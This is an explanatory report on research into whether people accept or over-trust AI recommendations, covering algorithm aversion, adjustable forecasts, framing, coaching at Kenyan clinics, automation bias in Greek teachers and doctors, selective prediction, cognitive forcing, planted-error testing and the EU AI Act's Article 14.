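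In Xu and colleagues' experiment, a prediction with a confidence score did at least as well as a written explanation for physicians reading images. A confidence score helps only if it is accurate. Written explanations seem riskiest on matters of opinion, where they raised acceptance most and the screeners had the least to check them against.

A transfer-credit tool could give faculty reasons they can check. If it listed the topics that appear in only one of the two syllabuses, a professor could compare the list with the syllabuses and reject a poor match. A fluent paragraph on why the courses are equivalent might lead professors to approve more matches without giving them anything to check.

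## Do control, framing, peer support and training raise acceptance?

An organisation that buys an AI recommendation tool can rarely rebuild the algorithm, but it can let staff adjust the output, present the tool as standard practice, ask respected colleagues to coach staff, or provide training. Researchers have tested the first two mainly on students and online workers. The best evidence on coaching comes from clinics in Kenya, where staff used a tool with real patients.

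### The average effect

*Interaction Context is Key* (Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe, 2025) combined 32 experiments on ways to reduce algorithm aversion. The average across 89 measured effects was 0.23. Changes to the setting in which people encountered the algorithm worked best, with an average of 0.55.

These are standardised effects, which allow comparison between experiments that used different scales:

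$$\text{effect} = \frac{\text{average with the intervention} - \text{average without it}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

Suppose managers give a tool's advice an average weight of 0.40, with a standard deviation of 0.30. An effect of 0.23 would raise the average to 0.47, and an effect of 0.55 would raise it to about 0.57.

Converting the effects into accepted suggestions takes an extra assumption. If willingness to accept follows a bell curve and people accept whenever it passes some threshold, the effects would change acceptance rates as follows:

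| Acceptance rate before | After an effect of 0.23 | After an effect of 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 27% | 39% |
| 50% | 59% | 71% |
| 80% | 86% | 92% |

An average intervention would therefore gain 6 to 9 more acceptances per 100 suggestions, and a change to the setting 12 to 21.

Professionals would probably not respond by the same amount. The paper's abstract gives neither a separate figure for them nor the number of the 32 experiments that included them, and most experiments in this field use lay people. The average also measures how far aversion fell, not whether decisions improved.

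### Letting people adjust the forecast

People may object less to an imperfect forecast if they can change it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested this in three experiments published online in 2016. They had earlier found that people are less willing to use a model after seeing it make mistakes.

In the first experiment, 288 people in a university laboratory used nine facts about each of 20 real high school students to predict how the students had ranked on a maths test. A statistical model used the same facts, and the researchers told everyone that its forecasts missed by 17.5 percentiles on average. Most participants had to decide in advance whether to use the model's forecasts or their own, and they earned up to $5 for accuracy. The second experiment repeated the task with 816 online workers and tighter limits on how much they could change the model's forecasts.

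| Participants | Changes allowed to the model's forecasts | Chose the model |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | None | 32% |
| Laboratory | Overrule up to 10 of the 20 | 73% |
| Laboratory | Adjust each by up to 10 percentiles | 76% |
| Online | None | 47% |
| Online | Adjust each by up to 10 percentiles | 71% |
| Online | Adjust each by up to 5 percentiles | 71% |
| Online | Adjust each by up to 2 percentiles | 68% |

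An adjustment of two percentiles can do little to correct a forecast that misses by 17.5, so participants seem to have wanted some say in the result rather than the power to correct it. They also adjusted the forecasts less than they were allowed to. Those with a limit of two percentiles moved them by 1.3 on average, and those with a limit of ten moved them by 5.0. In a study by Bohlen and colleagues, participants predicting bicycle rentals also chose a model more often when they could adjust it.

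On the scale of the meta-analysis, the online increase from 47% to about 70% is an effect of roughly 0.6, and the laboratory increase from 32% to 76% is one of nearly 1.2.

Participants who could adjust the forecasts were also more accurate. The published test statistics imply that their average error was 0.5 to 0.6 standard deviations smaller in the laboratory and 0.3 to 0.4 smaller online. They did better because more of them used the model, not because their adjustments helped. Simmons told the magazine Knowledge at Wharton that people's adjustments make the forecasts worse.

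Allowing adjustments is worthwhile only if the extra use outweighs this damage. Suppose that people miss by 23 percentiles on their own. If 47% of them use the model unaltered, the average error is

$$0.47 \times 17.5 + 0.53 \times 23 = 20.4$$

If 70% use it, but their adjustments add one percentile to its error, the average error is

$$0.70 \times 18.5 + 0.30 \times 23 = 19.9$$

In this example, allowing adjustments reduces the average error unless they add more than about 1.8 percentiles to the model's own.

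How an employer should apply this finding is less clear, because professionals who use a recommendation tool can already reject its suggestions. A fourth laboratory group was closest to their situation. People in it saw each of the model's forecasts and could use it as much as they liked, and their own forecasts differed from the model's by 8.2 percentiles on average. The difference was 4.7 for people who chose to use the model and could adjust its forecasts by up to ten percentiles, but they may have had a higher opinion of the model from the start. A hospital that set such a limit would take part of the decision away from its doctors. Some suggestions, such as a match between two courses, also can't be adjusted slightly.

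The experiments therefore give employers a stronger reason to preserve employees' right to overrule a tool than to design new forms of control. In a supplementary experiment, people also preferred to use another participant's forecasts when they could modify them, so the appeal of control isn't specific to algorithms.

The third experiment tested whether the benefit lasts after people learn that the model makes errors. The researchers assigned 818 online workers to a method for their first ten forecasts, told them how accurate those forecasts had been, and let them choose a method for ten more. Those who could adjust the model's forecasts in the first round were more satisfied, more likely to believe the model was better than they were, and more likely to choose it again. This is encouraging, but the second round came minutes after the first, in the same survey.

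The evidence for a longer-lasting effect is an anecdote. Massey told Knowledge at Wharton about graduate schools that received a model's ranking of applicants as advice. The schools could change the ranking as much as they wanted and were sceptical at first, but over time they followed it almost completely. There was no comparison group, and Massey said the team still wanted to test professionals with real money at stake.

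### Presenting the algorithm as the usual method

People may judge an algorithm harshly partly because it is new. *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors* (Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler, 2025) tested this with 1,199 online workers in the United States.

In the first of two studies, participants read about a state that was reviewing how its colleges screen applicants. Some read that one college had relied on a human admissions officer for ten years, that about 85% of colleges did the same, and that colleges depended on these officers because algorithms were costly to develop. The others read an equivalent story in which the algorithm was the established method. In a test, either the officer or the algorithm then missed 16 of 30 former students who had failed to graduate. In the second study, participants read a similar story about a company that checks loudspeakers,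 in which the human or the algorithm missed 12 of 30 faulty ones.

At the end, participants recommended either people or algorithms for the next five years. The table shows the share who recommended algorithms:

| Task | Who made the mistakes | When people were the usual method | When algorithms were the usual method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions | Human | 45% | 82% |
| Admissions | Algorithm | 11% | 19% |
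| Loudspeakers | Human | 52% | 93% |
| Loudspeakers | Algorithm | 6% | 31% |

In every row, participants supported algorithms more when algorithms were the usual method, but the increase was much larger when a human had made the mistakes. Most participants who had read about an algorithm's mistakes still recommended people.

Tariq and colleagues conclude that the framing completely offset algorithm aversion in the admissions study, based on how often participants recommended whichever method had failed. Presenting algorithms as the usual method made these rates almost equal, mainly by reducing support for people after the officer's mistakes from 55% to 18%. Support for algorithms after the algorithm's mistakes rose only from 11% to 19%, so this framing would probably do little to make staff forgive a tool's errors.

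Participants' ratings of the mistakes followed the same pattern. On a six-point scale of how serious and worrying the admissions mistakes were, they rated the algorithm's mistakes 0.78 points higher than the officer's when officers were the usual method. The gap shrank to 0.31 points when algorithms were the usual method.

The framing also gave participants relevant information. A method that most of a sector has used for ten years probably works fairly well and would be expensive to replace, and Tariq and colleagues accept that preferring it could be rational. An employer can use this framing honestly only where it is true. Few institutions use AI for transfer credit, so an accurate description there would present the algorithm as the new method.

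Participants recommended a policy for an imaginary organisation straight after reading about it, without using a tool or deciding whether to accept its suggestions, so the studies can't show whether the framing would affect daily work or how long any effect would last. If the effect does carry over to daily work, acceptance may grow as a tool becomes common, even if the tool doesn't improve.

### Coaching and comparison with colleagues

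At Tapestry, employees seem to have accepted an opaque model partly because respected colleagues had helped develop it. Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, enlisted colleagues more deliberately. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) describes how Penda introduced AI Consult, a tool that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to look for errors in clinicians' notes during a visit. The clinicians were clinical officers, who complete three years of training and then a one-year internship.

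Penda began by changing how the tool fitted into clinicians' work. In an earlier version, clinicians had to click a button to get feedback. They did so in about 60% of visits, and often ignored feedback that was correct. The new version runs whenever a clinician finishes a section of the record, such as the diagnosis or the medication. A green tick means no concerns, and a yellow bell marks advice that the clinician can open. A red warning appears for serious problems. The clinician must acknowledge it but does not have to change her decision.

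Penda took several attempts to get the timing of the check right. It first considered running the check when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change. Early versions also gave too many red warnings about missing details in the patient's history, so Penda relaxed the threshold for those warnings.

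At the end of January 2025, Penda gave the tool to a random half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. It ran the tool silently for the other half to record the warnings they would have seen. The main measure was the share of visits that ended with at least one red warning unresolved.

Clinicians received training at the start but little further encouragement in the first month. At the beginning of that month, both groups left serious warnings unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, so showing clinicians the warnings made little difference.

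Penda then began what it calls active deployment. It appointed a high-performing clinician at each clinic as a "peer champion" to coach the others. In training sessions, clinical leaders discussed real cases in which a colleague had improved a patient's care by acting on a warning. Clinicians also learned how often they left warnings unresolved and how they ranked among their colleagues, and many were surprised. The share of visits with unresolved warnings fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others.

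Clinicians with the tool resolved more warnings and also triggered fewer. By the end, the first check produced a red warning in 35% of their visits, down from 45%, compared with 45% to 50% in the other group. If every visit that ended with a red warning also started with one, clinicians with the tool resolved the warning in about 43% of the visits that started with one. The other group, which saw no warnings, resolved 11% to 20%. On these figures, about half of the gap between the groups came from clinicians with the tool triggering fewer warnings.

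Korom and colleagues attribute the drop in first warnings to learning. Clinicians may also have learned to write notes that avoided warnings. By the end, a typical note was 600 characters in the group with the tool and 490 in the group without it.

To measure errors independently of the tool, 108 doctors rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used it. The table shows how much less often clinicians with the tool made each type of error:

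| Type of error | First month | Active deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 17% | 32% |
| Ordering tests | 14% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 6% (not significant) | 16% |
| Treatment | 4% (not significant) | 13% |

The larger reductions after the first month, which Korom and colleagues treat as evidence for active deployment, are weaker evidence than the table suggests. A rough calculation from the published confidence intervals indicates that only the change for history-taking is unlikely to be due to chance, and only just. History-taking is also the category in which a longer note would most easily look like better care.

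The software improved at around the same time. During the first month, Penda found that the tool's feedback was reaching many clinicians too late to use, and cut the average response time to under three seconds. Penda also revised the instructions that determined when warnings appeared. Early on, the red warnings had not always been visible. Nobody can tell how much of the later improvement came from coaching and how much from a faster, more reliable tool.

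The same problem affects the evidence on training. Results from the first month suggest that a training session doesn't achieve much when the tool is slow, but every clinician with the tool received the training, so there was no untrained group for comparison. Penda could measure the effects of training and coaching separately by giving every clinician the finished tool and choosing at random which clinics received training, coaching, both or neither.

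The coaching did not work for everyone. Among the clinicians who were best at resolving warnings, the share of visits with unresolved warnings fell from 20% to zero. The clinicians who left the most warnings unresolved did worse again towards the end of the seven weeks, and Korom and colleagues suspect they had lost interest in the tool. Acting on the warnings also took time. The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it.

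Penda's results are uncertain, but they come from nearly 40,000 real visits. In the experiments on adjustable forecasts and framing, participants responded to invented stories or made forecasts for small bonuses. OpenAI, which makes the underlying model, funded the Penda study and took part in the analysis.

### The same tool without extra incentives

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate trial of AI Consult that began at Penda four days after the first study ended. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool from April to July 2025. They added no incentives to use it, although Penda's usual audits, peer review and feedback continued.

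Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 red warnings and rated the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of cases. Clinicians followed it fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The reviewers thought that 716 of the 1,000 decisions about whether to follow the advice were unjustified, including at least 521 in which clinicians did not follow it fully. Clinicians were therefore still rejecting a lot of good advice, usually in part.

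These figures don't settle whether the effect of the coaching lasted. The first study counted visits with an unresolved warning, while the trial measured how fully clinicians followed each warning. Clinicians were resolving more warnings than before if following part of the advice usually cleared the warning, and fewer if it usually didn't.

The tool improved the clinicians' records but had no clear effect on patients. Reviewers who assessed the records were more likely to approve of the diagnosis and the treatment plan when the clinician had the tool (odds ratios about 1.7 for each). Within 14 days, treatment had failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of patients whose clinicians did not. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.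 Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

The comparison may also understate the tool's effect, because some clinicians in the trial's control group had probably used it during the first rollout and may have kept the habits they learned from its warnings.

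## When does readiness to accept AI advice become the problem?

The tool's advice in the second Kenyan trial was mostly sound, so clinicians who followed more of it would usually have been right to do so. But coaching, framing and control could also make people more willing to accept a tool's mistakes. Recent experiments with teachers and doctors suggest that some professionals already accept them too readily, even when they can see evidence that the AI is wrong.

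### Harsh and lenient marks in Greece

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment with 1,339 schoolteachers across Greece. Each teacher saw one student's answers to an exercise in the teacher's own subject, with a mark of 5 out of 10 and a checklist labelling each of the five parts as correct or incorrect. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the mark and others that an algorithmic grading system had, then asked each teacher what mark the work deserved.

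The 5 was always wrong. About half of the teachers saw a checklist with four correct parts, so the work deserved an 8 and the 5 was too harsh. The rest saw a checklist with only one correct part, so the work deserved a 2 and the 5 was too lenient. Goulas and colleagues measured how far each teacher's mark was from the fair one. A teacher who kept the 5 would be 3 points away.

| The mark of 5 was | Distance when a colleague gave it | Distance when AI gave it | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
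|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.38 | 1.58 | 0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

Teachers corrected an overly harsh mark less if they thought it came from AI. The researchers describe the gap as 22% larger, dividing the adjusted difference of 0.30 by 1.38. The raw averages differ by 0.20, or 14%. The adjustment accounts for the teachers' subjects, counties and backgrounds, which random assignment should already have balanced. It is therefore a little surprising that the adjustment increases the estimate by half, and 22% is best read as a rough figure.

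The source made no detectable difference to lenient marks, but the confidence interval is more than twice as wide as the one for harsh marks and includes effects of 0.30 in either direction. A separate test did show that the AI label affected harsh marks differently from lenient ones.

Most of the uncorrected error was unrelated to AI. Teachers who thought a colleague had given the harsh mark still gave marks that were 1.38 points from the fair one on average, although the checklist made the fair mark easy to work out. Some may have thought the five parts deserved unequal weight. The AI label added to teachers' tendency to stay close to whatever mark was already on the page.

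The label's effect on harsh marks was largest among humanities teachers (0.53 points), teachers who were confident with technology (0.49), those under 51 (0.46) and those with a master's degree or doctorate (0.44). Among science and maths teachers, less confident users, older teachers and those with only a bachelor's degree, the effect was small enough to be due to chance. In Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*, Megalokonomou worries that the people who promote AI in schools "may be the least likely to catch its errors". The data don't establish this, because an effect that is significant in one group and not in another may still be similar in both. Goulas and colleagues warn that the confidence intervals overlap for some of these comparisons, including age.

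### Distrust without vigilance

The teachers did not think highly of AI as a grader. On a scale from −5 to +5, they rated their belief that AI could grade fairly at 0.03 on average, their willingness to let it grade at −1.03, and the ethics of letting it grade at −1.33. They also rated the AI that had supposedly given the grade well below the colleague who had supposedly given it. Nearly half used AI at least weekly to prepare lessons, but only 16% actively encouraged other teachers to adopt it.

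Teachers' distrust of AI "didn't make them more vigilant", Megalokonomou told Dolan (2026) in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*. She compared the teachers' average opinion with their average behaviour, so this doesn't show that the teachers who distrusted AI most were the ones who deferred to it. The finding resembles a result from Gaube and colleagues' experiment, in which radiologists rated advice lower when they thought it came from AI but were just as accurate with it.

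Three quarters of the teachers who expressed reservations about AI in their written comments had moral concerns, mainly that it can't allow for a student's illness, learning difficulties or troubled home. That concern is an extra reason to raise a harsh mark from an AI, yet on average teachers raised harsh marks less when they came from an AI than when they came from a colleague.

Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers took harshness as a sign of a competent marker. In their analysis, perceived ability accounts for about 73% of the label's effect on harsh marks, and perceived responsibility for about 47%. These shares overlap, so they can add up to more than 100%. But teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's even when the mark was harsh, which is hard to reconcile with this explanation. If teachers left marks alone because they thought the marker was able, they should have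 corrected the AI more than the colleague. Teachers also gave these ratings after marking the work, so they may partly have been justifying what they had just done. The experiment shows that teachers deferred to harsh AI marks, but it doesn't establish why.

### Doctors and a mistaken classification

The Greek teachers saw only one piece of work, so they could not learn from experience. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether doctors would notice over many patients that an AI was wrong. Each doctor saw 60 invented patients with an invented disease, one at a time. An AI had supposedly classified 30 as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. The doctor chose whether to give each patient the drug and learned straight away whether the patient had recovered.

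The classification was useless because the drug had the same effect on both kinds of patient. It worked moderately well in one experiment and had no effect in the other. At the end, the doctors rated the drug's effectiveness for each kind of patient from 0 to 100. The correct answer was the recovery rate with the drug minus the rate without it.

| | Drug works (105 doctors) | Drug does nothing (118 doctors) |
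|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
| "High sensitivity" patients who received it | 89% | 78% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients who received it | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness, "high sensitivity" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness, "low sensitivity" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both | 50 | 0 |

Doctors who followed the classification made it look accurate. In the experiment with the working drug, the average doctor gave it to about 27 of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients and 17 of the 30 others. At the recovery rates in the table, about 19 of the "high sensitivity" patients and about 14 of the others would recover. A doctor who counted recoveries without separating treated from untreated patients would conclude that the classification was accurate. She would also have seen only about three untreated "high sensitivity"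 patients, too few for her to judge how such patients do without the drug.

The doctors who had the useless drug had much better evidence. On average, they left 19 "low sensitivity" patients untreated and would have seen about 13 of them recover, the same proportion as among patients who took the drug. They still rated the drug as moderately effective for these patients.

Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring to the AI may have been sensible. Doctors learn to follow established protocols unless they have a strong reason not to, and these doctors knew nothing about the disease. They also didn't know whether anyone had tested the AI, and many probably assumed that someone had. But the researchers argue that the doctors' final ratings should still have reflected the recoveries they had seen.

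The experiments can't show that AI in particular caused the problem, since no group received the same classification from a person. In an earlier study, the team found the same pattern among members of the public without presenting the classification as AI-based. Neither doctors' general view of AI nor their view of this system's reliability had a significant effect on how often they gave the drug.

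These doctors deferred too much, while the Danish physicians gave an AI tool's results too little weight. One likely reason is that the Danish physicians were judging a familiar infection and had already made their own estimates, which they could compare with the AI's results.

### Tools that stay silent when unsure

If people tend to accept a tool's mistakes, a developer can try to withhold them. In selective prediction, the tool estimates how likely each of its outputs is to be right, shows only those above some threshold, and otherwise displays a message that it has no suggestion. Suppose a tool is right in 95% of 800 easy cases and 60% of 200 hard ones. If it shows no suggestions for the hard cases, it withholds 80 of its 120 wrong suggestions, but also 120 right ones.

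Developers have mostly tested this idea in simulations, which assume that when the tool gives no advice, professionals decide as they would without it. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested that assumption with 259 clinicians from hospitals in nine American states. The clinicians decided how to treat patients in written cases drawn from the records of people with acute respiratory failure. Three common causes of this condition, which can occur together, are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung disease. Each cause needs its own treatment, so every case required three decisions.

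Each clinician saw three cases without AI and then six with it. For those six, 125 clinicians saw the AI's score for all three causes. For the other 134, the researchers hid selected scores, almost all of which were wrong, and instead showed a message that the model "defers to you". The table covers only the decisions for which the researchers had marked the AI's score for hiding.

| | No AI | AI's score shown | AI's score hidden |
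|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Patients treated unnecessarily, among those who did not need the treatment | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Patients left untreated, among those who needed the treatment | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Wrong scores made clinicians less accurate. Hiding those scores recovered part of the lost accuracy and eliminated the extra unnecessary treatment. But clinicians missed as many needed treatments when the scores were hidden as when they saw the wrong scores, and more than when they worked without AI. In respiratory failure, a missed treatment may do more harm than an unnecessary one, so a hospital could reduce total errors and still make patients worse off.

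Clinicians may have assumed that a hidden score meant the AI did not think the patient had the condition. They had to tick a box confirming that this was not necessarily so, but some may have forgotten by the time they reached a case. Jabbour and colleagues also suggest that the diagnoses with visible scores came to mind more easily than the hidden one. Among the 181 clinicians who had not used such tools at work before, the share of patients left untreated was 13 percentage points higher with the hidden scores than without AI, compared with only 2 points higher among the 78 who had. Practice might therefore solve the problem, but the experienced users were also older and more often physicians, and the researchers did not test these differences for statistical significance.

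The rise in missed treatments may partly reflect tiredness or haste, because the cases without AI always came first. A third group that worked without AI throughout would have settled the matter. The researchers also used the patients' true diagnoses to decide which advice to hide. A working tool would have to estimate which of its outputs were wrong, so it would hide more good advice and show more bad advice than theirs did.

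Abstaining could have a benefit beyond the cases in which the AI withholds its advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) proposes that abstaining affects whether people accept advice by changing how much mental effort the advice takes to deal with. The paper cites a field study in which radiologists in two of three departments found it so demanding to reconcile the AI's output with their own reading that they stopped taking the AI into account. A tool that offered fewer doubtful suggestions might keep such users. But abstaining may not reduce effort, since clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study rated cases as slightly harder when the AI withheld scores (1.27 out of 4) than when it showed them all (1.20).

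### Making people think before they accept

Cognitive forcing keeps the AI's suggestion available but interrupts the habit of accepting it. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where staff use checklists or pause for a "diagnostic time-out" to avoid snap judgments (*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, 2026).

In the best-known test with AI, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed photographs of meals to 199 online workers. Participants had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly in three quarters of the questions. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation at once. Others used one of three forcing designs:

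- They answered first, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer.
- They waited 30 seconds for the suggestion to appear.
- They saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.

On questions where the AI picked the wrong ingredient, participants working without AI found the right one 49% of the time. Those who saw the AI's suggestion and explanation at once found it only 8% of the time, and those who used a forcing design found it 27% of the time. Forcing substantially reduced the share who followed the AI to the wrong ingredient, from 64% to 48%, but participants would still have done better on these questions without AI.

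Forcing designs did not make people more accurate overall. Participants found the right ingredient 57% of the time with a forcing design and 56% without one. Because forcing improved their accuracy when the AI was wrong, it must have reduced their accuracy when the AI was right. The published averages imply a drop from about 72%, when participants saw the correct suggestion immediately, to about 67% with forcing. The designs are therefore most useful where accepting a wrong suggestion does much more damage than rejecting a right one.

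Forcing designs also take time. A 30-second wait on each of 20 decisions adds ten minutes, which a busy doctor may not have. The evidence that users dislike these designs is weaker than later papers suggest. Participants rated them as more complex (2.95 out of 5, against 2.64), but the small differences in trust and in wanting to use the system could be due to chance. The more participants liked and trusted the system, the worse they tended to do when it was wrong, so a hospital that picked the version its staff enjoyed most could end up with the one that let through the most errors.

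The benefit of forcing also depends on how much a person enjoys mental effort. When Buçinca and colleagues required answers to have both the right ingredient and the best replacement, forcing raised accuracy when the AI was wrong from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy mental effort. Among those who enjoy it less, accuracy rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people predicted violence by psychiatric patients. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the AI's influence, particularly among people who don't enjoy mental effort.

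Some further evidence supports asking for the professional's own judgment first. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which people deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation before deciding for themselves. Physicians did so too, especially when the recommendation came with an explanation from a language model. But people who have committed to an answer may defend it against good advice. The American radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment already gave an AI about a quarter of the weight it deserved, and a design that made them more attached to their own readings would make that worse.

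No design has improved reliance consistently. Raees and Papangelis count seven experiments in which an intervention made reliance more appropriate, five in which it made it less appropriate, and six with no clear effect. Cognitive forcing and offering a second opinion were among the successes, but displaying the AI's uncertainty made no difference.

### Measuring acceptance of right and wrong suggestions

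An organisation can find out whether its staff accept too much or too little by recording how often they accept right suggestions and how often they accept wrong ones. In this hypothetical example, a tool is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, and a hospital runs a campaign to encourage its use:

| | Before the campaign | After the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Right suggestions accepted | 720 of 900 (80%) | 828 of 900 (92%) |
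| Wrong suggestions accepted | 20 of 100 (20%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |
| Overall acceptance rate | 74% | 88% |

The campaign is a success by the overall rate, but staff accepted 30 more wrong suggestions as well as 108 more right ones, and became worse at telling them apart. The campaign did more harm than good if accepting a wrong suggestion is more than 3.6 times as harmful as rejecting a right one. If the tool were right in only 75% of cases and staff behaved the same way, that threshold would fall to 1.2.

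In everyday work, nobody knows at the time which AI suggestions are wrong, so researchers plant errors in cases with known answers. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial held in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All the participating physicians had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. The other half received the originals, so the difference between the groups measures how much wrong advice worsens diagnosis even among trained doctors.

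A hospital or college could run a similar test with old cases. It would replace some of the tool's suggestions with the kinds of mistakes the tool makes, mix them with correct suggestions, and count how many of each its staff accept. A test in live work would need software that reveals each planted error before anyone acts on it.

The Greek experiment included only wrong marks, and the experiments on patient classification used only a worthless classification. They show that professionals can defer too much, but not how much the same readiness to accept advice would help them with a tool that is usually right. A fair test needs both right and wrong suggestions. The wrong ones should err in both directions, because the teachers treated harsh and lenient mistakes differently, and hiding the AI's scores reduced unnecessary treatments but not missed ones.

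Recording the professional's own answer before she sees the AI's advice makes the results easier to interpret, because the hospital can exclude mistakes she would have made alone. This step slows her down, but it also serves as a forcing design, since it requires her to think through the case herself first.

A test with many planted errors could make staff seem more careful than they are, because people who rarely meet an error in their normal work may stop looking for them. Half of the AI-assisted cases in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment contained at least one misleading score, whereas a good tool might be wrong in one case out of 20. Small tests are also imprecise. If staff accept 10 of 50 planted errors, the true acceptance rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 33%, which is precise enough to reveal a serious problem in a department but not to rank individuals.

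### The legal duty on automation bias

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems, addresses automation bias. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as amended in July 2026. The provider of such a system, usually its developer, must supply it in a way that enables the people who oversee it to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output. This applies particularly to systems that provide information or recommendations for people's decisions. The overseers must also be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it.

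This duty does not apply yet. It was due to take effect in August 2026, but an amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The amendment came into force on 27 July 2026 (Future of Life Institute, *AI Act Documents*). The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in an annex to the Act (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*). These include some uses in education and employment (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*), probably including tools that mark students' work. For high-risk AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, the rules will apply from 2 August 2028.

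Knowing that AI can be wrong may not stop professionals from deferring to it. The Greek teachers were already sceptical of AI marking and still deferred to its harsh marks. Megalokonomou, whose team is developing a training programme for teachers, told Monash University that "It's not enough to just tell people AI can be wrong". She wants to show them when their own judgment is likely to fail. The programme has no published results yet.

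Article 14 also requires that people be able to oversee a system "effectively", which is a stricter standard than awareness, but it sets no test of whether they catch errors. It allows providers to specify oversight measures for the organisation using the system, which could include a test with planted errors. Without such a test, a school might try to satisfy the clause on automation bias with a warning in the user manual, and never learn how many wrong marks its teachers leave uncorrected.
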